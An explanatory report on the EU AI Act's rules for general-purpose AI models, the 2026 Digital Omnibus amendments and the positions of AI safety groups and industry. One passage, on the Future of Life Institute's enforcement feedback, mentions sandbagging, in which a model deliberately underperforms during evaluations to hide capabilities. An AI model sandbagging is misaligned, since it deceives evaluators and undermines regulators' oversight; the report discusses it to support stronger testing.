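# AI safety organisations' defence of the AI Act's general-purpose AI rules during the omnibus

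## The AI Act's two sets of rules and what the omnibus changed

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. In 2025 and 2026 the EU amended it through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI (the omnibus). The omnibus postponed the rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, but not the rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. During the negotiations, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and other AI safety groups argued that the duties on developers of the most capable models should be neither delayed nor weakened. Their position depends on the Act's distinction between models and systems.

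### Models and systems

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions and safeguards, usually for a particular job. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform a wide range of tasks, so companies can build the same model into a coding assistant, a customer-service chatbot and a program that ranks job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 1 lists the requirements for high-risk AI systems separately from the rules for GPAI models.

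Whether the high-risk rules apply to an AI system depends on its "intended purpose", which in law is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name; the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls in one of the sensitive areas in Annex III of the Act. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I covers, or is itself such a product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a sensitive use, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. A company that used the same underlying model to recommend restaurants would have no high-risk duties.

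This way of sorting does not work for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. The Act therefore places duties on the model's developer regardless of how customers use the model, with more duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model.

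Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

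### What the model rules require

Chapter V of the Act contains the model rules, chiefly in Articles 53 and 55. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
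- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightholders' opt-outs from data mining;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the model rules.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

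Article 55 adds duties for providers of those models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. *Article 55* also requires cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. For example, someone who stole the model's weights could run it without any of its developer's safeguards.

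These duties are broad, and phrases such as "assess and mitigate" leave developers to work out much of the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document of July 2025, supplies that detail. Until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard from one of the European standards bodies, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The Code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard, because only compliance with the standard creates a presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers.

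The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

### How the omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly because the standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready. The latest start dates would have been 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

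The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. On 16 June Parliament replaced its March position with the negotiated text (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

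The negotiators dropped the link to standards and turned the two latest dates into fixed ones. The table compares the timetable before and after.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Model rules: duties on providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Model rules: enforcement by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Model rules: models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
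| High-risk systems, Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50: transparency duties in general | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Article 50(2): marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

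The final text of the omnibus leaves the dates for models unchanged. Article 113(b) of the Act, in the original wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applies Chapter V from 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the omnibus as published, replaces points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and adds a point (d), but does not change point (b). Enforcement starts on the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because point (b) makes an exception for Article 101, on fines for model providers, and does not mention the part of the Act on supervising them. The omnibus also leaves Article 111(3), which gives older models extra time, as it was. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* likewise advises companies that the regulation does not suspend or defer the GPAI obligations.

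The omnibus makes one amendment to Chapter V, on codes of practice, and leaves the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. Now the Commission assesses whether a code covers those duties and publishes its assessment. According to the regulation's preamble, codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval, but providers may still rely on a code the Commission has found adequate.

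The proposal does not seem to have been aimed at relieving model developers. The Commission estimated that its changes could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. According to Niestadt, €222.75 million of this would come from softening a duty to train staff in AI literacy, up to €204 million from the later high-risk dates, and €2.5 million from lighter treatment of medium-sized companies. These three savings account for almost the whole estimate.

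### The duty to mark AI-generated content

One of the omnibus's postponements applies to Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Article 50 belongs to Chapter IV of the Act and applies to systems, so this postponement does not delay the rules for GPAI models. The two are easy to confuse because many of the companies with the marking duty also develop GPAI models, and the new deadline expressly covers "general-purpose AI systems". A chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, and the network inside it is the model.

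The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, and the final text gave them four, until 2 December 2026. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had no grace period. The other transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, started on 2 August 2026 as planned. Article 50 also provides for codes of practice on marking and labelling content, which can be confused with the separate Code that providers use for Articles 53 and 55.

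### The AI Office's powers over systems

The omnibus left the model rules nearly unchanged but expanded the role of the AI Office, which supervises compliance with them. The 2024 Act already allowed the office to monitor an AI system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The omnibus expressly makes that competence exclusive and extends it to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. The office's competence now also covers AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who developed the model.

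The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. It can demand information and access to the system, inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's commitments legally binding, and impose fines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office first. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to take up the case, and the AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act.

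National authorities remain responsible for some systems that run on the provider's own model. These exceptions, which do not include hiring systems, cover systems related to Annex I products, those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

### An example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose that a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which a model processes text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token: about two to make a prediction and four to correct the network afterwards. This gives

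6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

or 3.6 times the threshold. With the same data, a model of 100 billion parameters would need 9 × 10^24 operations and fall just short of it.

The company builds a tool that ranks CVs and puts it on the EU market on 1 October 2026, without selling the model separately. The model rules still apply because, under the Act's preamble, a developer that markets its own system also places the model inside it on the market, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. By launch day at the latest, the company must have the technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary that Article 53 requires, and must meet the Article 55 duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission can enforce all of these duties from that day. The omnibus changed none of this, nor did it change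 the 2 August 2027 deadline that would apply if the company had already placed the model on the market in June 2025.

The omnibus delays the high-risk duties for the company and for employers using its tool until 2 December 2027, fourteen months after the launch. Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied from the day of launch. The company would have had to run a risk management system, check its training and testing data for bias, keep logs, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it. Employers' duties would have included human oversight and telling applicants about the tool's use.

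Even then, the high-risk rules may not apply to this tool. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the preamble, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. Without a significant design change, the company can keep selling the tool to private employers after December 2027 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. (If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030.) The 2024 Act contained the same exemption, but it would not have helped a tool launched in October 2026. The later date therefore gives companies more time to prepare and also increases the number of products that may stay outside the rules. It is hard to tell how often this will happen, because software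 changes constantly and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one would count as a significant design change.

The AI Office supervises both the model and the tool here because the same company made them, while national authorities supervise the employers that buy the tool. If a separate recruitment firm had licensed the model and built the tool itself, the model's developer would keep the duties under Articles 53 and 55 and would have to give the firm documentation. The firm would be the provider of the high-risk system and would get the extra time, and a national authority would supervise it.

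## Which organisations and researchers defended the model rules, and what they asked for

The omnibus did not change the timetable for the model rules, so AI safety groups had no delay to oppose there. They did most of their campaigning for these rules in mid-2025, before the Commission proposed the omnibus, when companies were lobbying to weaken the Code and suspend the Act's deadlines. During the 2026 negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) commented on a separate regulation about enforcing the model rules. The safety groups that commented on the omnibus itself wrote mostly about high-risk systems.

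### Four safety groups and the drafting of the Code

Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy and research, writes a newsletter on the AI Act. The Future Society is an AI governance non-profit. Pour Demain is a think tank that works on AI policy in Switzerland and Brussels. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, is a Paris non-profit that runs training, does research and informs the public about the risks of AI.

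Drafting of the Code began in September 2024. Thirteen scientists led the work, and about 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society contributed through four working groups, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission lists AI safety experts among the contributors, but individual organisations' roles are harder to establish. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, says it took part in the plenary and in three of the four working groups. A search found no similar accounts from FLI, The Future Society, Pour Demain or CeSIA, so their contributions to the text remain unclear.

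The Future Society's public role in the dispute over the Code is better documented. Amin Oueslati, a senior associate there, wrote the article of 30 June 2025 with Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director responsible for fundamental rights. They objected that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft while the other participants waited. They also argued that some in the EU had begun to judge the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which gave companies a reason to withhold their signatures until the text was weakened. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

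Nemitz and Oueslati asked the Commission to hold firm. They argued that it did not need companies to sign the Code, because any that refused would still have to comply with the Act by other means. They also said the Commission could itself adopt the Code, possibly in a stricter version, making it the official standard for every provider. The omnibus later weakened this last argument by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

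### The letter of 25 June 2025

Five days before that article, more than 40 academics and organisations had written to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, urging her to resist pressure to weaken the Code. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, Daron Acemoglu, who shared that year's prize in economics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. CAIDP and Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, also signed. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, Muller rejected the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and compared a developer who cannot work within rules to a carmaker who cannot build a car with brakes.

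The published accounts do not identify the organisers. They name only a few of the signatories, so it is unclear whether any of the four safety groups signed.

The signatories' main factual claim was that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" when they released models. The quotation comes from CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn*, which gives no examples to support it. The fullest account of the requests is CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, published by a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups. The signatories asked for:

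- mandatory testing by outside parties for models that could pose systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to launch quickly would not influence the results;
- regular updates to the Code as risks and technical standards change, with an emergency procedure for imminent large-scale threats;
- 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for the wider AI Office team, in line with the team that enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, and recruitment of leading safety and security experts from around the world.

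They defended the Code as a proportionate minimum, estimating that most of its obligations would fall on five to fifteen companies and would overlap with what the industry already did. The Code therefore looks easy to follow. The claim about reduced testing suggests why it would still be needed, since a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever a competitor is about to release a model.

CADE says the whole coalition criticised the March 2025 draft for weakening safeguards by making assessments of fundamental-rights risks optional. CAIDP presents this criticism as its own, which seems more likely, because CAIDP had made similar objections in its comments on that draft and the complaint fits poorly with a letter that praised the Code as carefully crafted. The coalition did argue that weaker rules would shift the burden of compliance to start-ups and other small companies, which often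 build products on someone else's model and depend on its developer for information about it.

### The Commission's promise of "no pause"

At the same time, a broader campaign sought to "stop the clock" by suspending the Act's deadlines. The Polish government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, had suggested this in early June 2025. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* on 8 July that the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier had answered the calls for delay by saying there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". Regnier was not replying to the letter of 25 June, whose signatories had asked for a stronger Code and more staff.

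The Commission kept to this answer for the model rules, and the duties started to apply on schedule that August. But it changed its position on high-risk systems within months. It opened a call for evidence on digital simplification in the autumn, and on 19 November it proposed the delay that became law the following summer.

### What the safety groups said about the omnibus

A search found no statement by FLI on how the omnibus treats the model rules. The search did not cover replies to the Commission's consultations, including the autumn call for evidence, so FLI may have given its view there. The search also found no statement by The Future Society on the omnibus after the proposal appeared.

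The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter mainly reports what others have published, and their views should not be attributed to FLI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* summarised the position Parliament had adopted in March 2026 and analyses from several organisations, including an Amnesty International article that condemned the omnibus as deregulation. It also summarised an overview by FLI's Eliška Andrš of how the Commission, national authorities, downstream companies and a panel of scientists can act against model providers. Andrš explained the existing law, and the summary contains no opinion on the omnibus.

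CeSIA opposed the later dates for high-risk systems in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, an undated newsletter written after the proposal. It argued that Article 41 of the Act already let the Commission issue temporary "common specifications" if technical standards were late. CeSIA also opposed the Commission's proposal to drop a registration requirement for the public EU database. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that works in a sensitive area but judges its own system not to be high-risk must register that system. Dropping the requirement would have made such decisions much harder for outsiders to check.

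CeSIA introduced the changes as a substantial loosening of the rules for generative AI. This is misleading, because the changes it criticised concern high-risk systems, and it did not mention the dates for models. CeSIA also called the delay a dangerous precedent that could encourage further demands to relax EU law. Such demands could eventually extend to the model rules.

The AI Standards Lab, a non-profit that works on technical standards for AI safety, is the only safety group found to have addressed both the high-risk rules and the model rules. Marcel Mir Teijeiro and Koen Holtman wrote its recommendations for the final negotiations between Parliament and the Council, and Future of Life Institute staff summarised them in the newsletter. On high-risk systems, they welcomed the return of the registration duty and preferred the Council's plan to keep the existing obligations for regulated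 products. On models, they backed Parliament's plan to make developers share responsibility when another company builds a high-risk system on their model, unless the developer had clearly stated that it did not intend such uses. They also supported a legal requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources. These two proposals would have added requirements for model developers and their supervisor, while most of the omnibus debate was about how much to remove.

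### FLI's requests on enforcement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its most detailed statement of this period on the model rules in April 2026, while Parliament and the Council were preparing to negotiate the omnibus. In March, the Commission had published a draft implementing regulation on how it would evaluate general-purpose AI models and conduct cases that could end in fines. FLI's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supported much of the draft and made seven recommendations.

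Testers' access to the models was a central issue. The Act allows the Commission to test a model through an API, an interface for sending it requests, and by "further appropriate technical means". The draft specified that these include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. FLI welcomed this because a tester who can only send requests and read answers may miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It cited METR, a non-profit evaluator, which had acknowledged that its set-up for testing OpenAI's o3 model was not robust to sandbagging. FLI also asked for access to each model both with and without its safeguards. Testers need the version without safeguards to find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is capable of fulfilling it.

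FLI also wanted to bar experts with current ties to a GPAI provider from serving as evaluators, including ties through research funding, computing access or a seat on an advisory board. For past ties it proposed an exemption until 2 August 2028, accepting some risk of bias in the first two years of enforcement because few qualified people work outside the companies. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert automatically. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a provider.

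Future of Life Institute further asked the Commission to:

- confirm that it can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on models already in use and after a case has opened;
- keep complainants' identities confidential, since a company that builds on a model could lose access to it or face worse prices;
- set out the grounds and procedure for periodic penalty payments, which put continuing pressure on a company that has not complied;
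- publish summaries of its evaluations, and let civil society groups and researchers submit evidence in its cases.

All this concerns the strength of the Commission's powers, not when they would start. The Future of Life Institute returned to enforcement after the omnibus became law. In November, its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by Uuk and Andrš, commented on procedures for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection for third parties who supply information, and for equal treatment on time limits.

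Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, made a similar case with Russell and several members of the European Parliament in an open letter to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over GPAI models with systemic risk, according to an undated notice from CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups also urged EU leaders to back full enforcement in November 2026.

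### Which groups also defended the high-risk rules

Digital-rights and consumer groups ran a separate campaign against changes to the Act, and the signatories of their joint letters show how far the safety groups joined it.

The first letter was the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. It dates from 9 July 2025, four months before the proposal. In it, 43 organisations and nine individual experts opposed any delay to the Act and any reopening of its text, for both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The Future Society signed, but FLI, Pour Demain and CeSIA did not.

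On 8 April 2026, 32 organisations and two individuals signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by HOPE, the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation. They opposed Parliament's plan to remove Section A of Annex I, the list through which the high-risk rules apply directly to products such as medical devices and toys. They wanted to keep these products within the rules and made no request about the starting dates. The signatories included Pour Demain and, signing in a personal capacity, Laura Caroli, who has written about the Act with Uuk. TÜV Verband and TIC Council also signed. They represent companies that test and certify products and so have a commercial interest in such requirements.

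A week later, on 15 April, 41 organisations asked the EU institutions to reject the omnibus altogether. Their letter, published by EDRi, focused on high-risk systems. They objected to the lack of an impact assessment, the remaining cuts to what the public database would show, and limits on fundamental-rights bodies' power to demand documents directly from companies and public institutions. None of the four safety groups signed. After negotiators reached their deal in May, Amnesty International and eight other organisations, including EDRi, again called for rejection. No safety group was among those named.

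The table lists the statements by date and separates those made before the proposal from those about it.

| Date | Group | Statement | About the omnibus? | Rules addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Future Society (Oueslati) | Article on the Code | No, earlier | Model rules |
| July 2025 | The Future Society | Joint letter against delay or reopening | No, earlier | Both |
| After 19 November 2025 | CeSIA | Newsletter | Yes | High-risk: dates and registration |
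| Spring 2026 | AI Standards Lab | Recommendations to negotiators | Yes | Both |
| April 2026 | Pour Demain | Joint letter on Annex I | Yes | High-risk: products covered |
| April 2026 | FLI | Feedback on enforcement | No, separate regulation | Model rules |

The safety groups therefore did not share a policy of giving up the high-risk rules to protect the model rules. FLI came closest to defending the model rules alone, but its absence from the letters is weak evidence that it accepted the high-risk delay. An organisation may not sign a joint letter because it disagrees with one paragraph, prefers to write its own submission, or never received an invitation.

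## The argument for treating model rules and high-risk deadlines differently

On 3 July 2025, a month before the model rules started to apply, the heads of some of Europe's largest companies sent the Commission an open letter with the subject line "Stop the Clock". They asked for a two-year pause in both the model rules and the high-risk rules. Laura Caroli, a former adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk of FLI replied a week later in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), which gave the fullest reasons found for starting the model rules on time.

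### The chief executives' letter

The signatories accepted that AI needs regulation. According to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), they complained that EU rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". They wanted to give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. On models, they added that the Code, due from the AI Office in early May, had still not appeared. Finishing the Code would have met only part of their demand, because they also wanted the law to change.

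Caroli and Uuk count 46 chief executives, while the list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* has 50 names. Four are associations or networks, such as the German AI Association, which probably explains the difference. The signatories include Mistral, a French developer of language models, but most of the companies, such as Airbus, Carrefour and Lufthansa, are better known as users of AI than as developers. A pause could also have left those that build on other companies' models without the information that Article 53 entitles them to.

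The Commission was already treating the two sets of rules differently. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen planned to decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, based partly on whether the standards were ready. The Commission was not considering a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

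### Caroli and Uuk's reply

Caroli and Uuk opposed the whole pause, but nearly all their evidence concerns models. They never mention the late standards for high-risk systems, so the contrast between a finished Code and missing standards is an inference from their article. The table lists their six claims, and its last column is also inferred because they do not compare the two sets of rules.

| Claim | What Caroli and Uuk wrote | Does it also defend the high-risk dates? |
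|---|---|---|
| Companies have a means of complying | The Code is finished | No, the standards were late |
| The duties come from the Act | Articles 53 and 55 contain them, and companies have known the start date since 2024 | Yes, the Act also contains the high-risk duties |
| The strictest duties reach few companies | Only developers of models with systemic risk have them | No, the high-risk rules reach many companies |
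| Those companies already do much of the work | Many follow voluntary commitments and have published safety frameworks | No, the evidence concerns model developers |
| Delay penalises companies that prepared | Early movers acted in good faith | Yes |
| The public wants the rules on time | Surveys in three countries show large majorities | Yes, if the surveys asked about the whole Act |

A limited search found no safety group that accepted the high-risk delay, and both The Future Society and CeSIA opposed delaying those rules.

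### The finished Code and the missing standards

The scientists who drafted the Code presented an overview of the final text to participants, including model developers, on 3 July. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, hours after Caroli and Uuk's article appeared. Caroli and Uuk disclosed that FLI took part in the drafting, but not what it contributed.

The high-risk rules had no equivalent. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, expected only a few of the standards by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027. In *AI omnibus* (2026), it says the standards are delayed because the law is new and complex and because serious work could begin only after its adoption. The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) estimated that companies would depend on up to 35 standards and that even one typically takes at least 12 months to implement.

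Supervision was also late. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities, said Hanane Taidi, the head of TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that, until governments named them, the companies that check high-risk products could not receive the official status they needed. The model rules did not depend on these authorities or companies because the Commission alone enforces them. DIGITALEUROPE itself noted that the model duties already applied with the support of a code "in the absence of harmonised standards". This comes closer to explicitly stating the contrast between the model rules and the high-risk rules than anything in Caroli and Uuk's article.

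Industry's complaint about timing still had some merit. The Code was published two months late, only 23 days before the duties applied. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors had argued that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that the rules were in the Act, that the Code was voluntary, and that companies could comply by other means. This answers the legal point better than the practical one, because a developer reading Article 55 in 2024 could not tell from it what the Commission would accept as compliance.

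Their account of enforcement is a better answer. They expected the AI Office to give companies that signed the Code time to implement it, and to begin with dialogue when a company did not sign. The duties were legally binding, but fines could not follow for another year. Companies had almost 13 months to adjust between the Code's publication and the first possible fines, slightly more than the 12 months that BDI and DIGITALEUROPE say they need to absorb a standard.

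The Act requires model evaluations to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In its October 2025 submission to the Commission's call for evidence on the omnibus, Meta (2025) argued that no such standards existed and that researchers did not agree on which measurements or thresholds to use. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model rules were ready, because a company could follow the Code's procedures carefully and still fail to detect a dangerous capability. But immature tests are a weak reason to delete the whole of Chapter V, as Meta wanted. The reference to the state of the art allows the required methods to improve, and companies would have less reason to improve them without the evaluation duty.

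The appeal to the text of the Act could also apply to the rules for high-risk systems, a point Caroli and Uuk do not discuss. Harmonised standards are voluntary too, so a maker of hiring software could in principle comply with the high-risk rules without using them. If the text was enough notice for model developers, it was enough for that company as well. DIGITALEUROPE answers that most companies prefer to rely on standards, particularly small firms with few people working on regulation. The case for treating the two sets of rules differently then depends on the kind of company each covers.

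### Few companies, with safety practices already in place

Caroli and Uuk's strongest argument for separating the two sets of rules is that they apply to different kinds of companies. The strictest model duties apply only to the handful of companies that develop models with systemic risk, and most of these companies have large legal and technical teams. The high-risk rules cover a much wider group, from machinery manufacturers to small software firms.

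The cost figures are consistent with this difference, although interested parties supplied several of them. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, from the European Round Table for Industry and other groups, cites a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year afterwards. It also cites an initial cost of €600,000 from a study by the German AI Association, which signed the chief executives' letter. Meta put the cost of the model rules at millions of euros per model release, plus tens of full-time technical staff, but gave no breakdown. The model rules may cost each company more, but the companies with the strictest duties are much better able to pay.

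Whether the rules cover only a handful of companies depends on the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Armangau reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated and regretted that the omnibus did not raise it. Meta objected to using training compute at all, arguing that a very large translation model might be harmless, while a smaller model trained for influence operations could do serious damage. It also noted that the AI Office's guidelines allow a 30% error in compute estimates.

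The Act partly addresses these points, because the threshold creates only a presumption and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A 30% error matters only for models close to the threshold. Meta's example of a dangerous smaller model also weakens CCIA's request for a higher threshold, under which fewer models would be presumed risky.

Caroli and Uuk also argued that many of these companies already did much of what the Act requires. They had made safety commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and many published their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, acknowledged in Paris that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. Caroli and Uuk thought the published frameworks fell short mainly on transparency and copyright.

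This claim can support either side, because the law burdens companies less but also adds less if they already do much of what it requires. Meta made the second point, describing the model rules as "safety theater" that diverts engineers from proven safety measures to paperwork. The case for legal duties therefore depends on what voluntary practice leaves out. The signatories of the June 2025 letter complained of one such gap, reduced safety testing. The law also covers developers that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta.

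Other companies objected to the Code but signed it anyway. Kent Walker of Google warned that it risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", but Google signed, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) treats this as a sign that technology companies complain but mostly try to comply. The signatures suggest that the Code's demands were feasible, but they are weaker evidence about the cost of meeting them, because a company that refused to sign would have had to prove its compliance in some other way.

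The evidence that the model rules harm competitiveness is thin. Meta reported that only 20% of founders expected the AI Act to have a positive effect, and that more than 70 listed companies named it as a business risk in filings to the US financial regulator. These figures reflect expectations about the whole Act rather than lost investment, so they cannot show what the model rules cost Europe or whether delaying only those rules would have helped.

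### Fairness to early movers, and public opinion

Caroli and Uuk argued that delay would penalise companies that had worked to comply before the deadline. This argument applies equally to medical-device manufacturers and model developers. It became stronger for model developers once their duties began in August 2025, because a later pause would have suspended rules they were already following, whereas the high-risk duties had not yet started.

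Their claim about public opinion is hard to assess. They wrote that surveys showed a "large majority" in France, Germany and Spain in favour of keeping to the planned timetable, but they did not name the organisation that commissioned the surveys or give the wording of the questions. Such surveys are sensitive to wording, and respondents may know little about the difference between a model rule and a high-risk rule. Even a reliable result would show support for the Act's timetable in general, not for giving priority to the model rules.

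### What industry asked for in 2026

After the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk rules, the main industrial federations focused on that delay. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a separate, faster law for this, so that the deadline would not rush the rest of the negotiations. BDI wanted the same procedure and a 24-month delay. It listed Articles 51 and 54, which concern GPAI models, among the provisions it thought needed amending, but left them out of its summary of priorities. ERT and its co-signatories called for a standalone delay without mentioning models.

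DIGITALEUROPE did make one request that would have weakened supervision of models. It wanted to delete the reference to source code in Article 92(3), which governs the Commission's access to a model during an evaluation. It argued that access to source code endangers cybersecurity and trade secrets while adding little to what documents and audits reveal. The request conflicted with the broader access for testers that FLI supported two months later.

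Others still wanted to pause the model rules. *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), from the German internet industry association eco, asked the EU to extend the delay to models, with transition periods of up to 24 months. Meta's *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity* went further and sought a single starting date for the whole Act, no earlier than August 2028. Meta's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's digital ministry on 26 March 2026, according to *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the Lobbyregister, the country's public record of lobbying. The entry also lists the subsidiary as a member of eco, so the two requests may not be wholly independent.

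eco's reason goes directly against the separation. Many GPAI models can work on their own or as part of a high-risk system, it argued, so different timetables create legal uncertainty and discourage investment. But the original Act already started the model rules a year before most of the high-risk rules. This order can also help companies further down the chain, which are entitled to information from model developers before their own duties begin.

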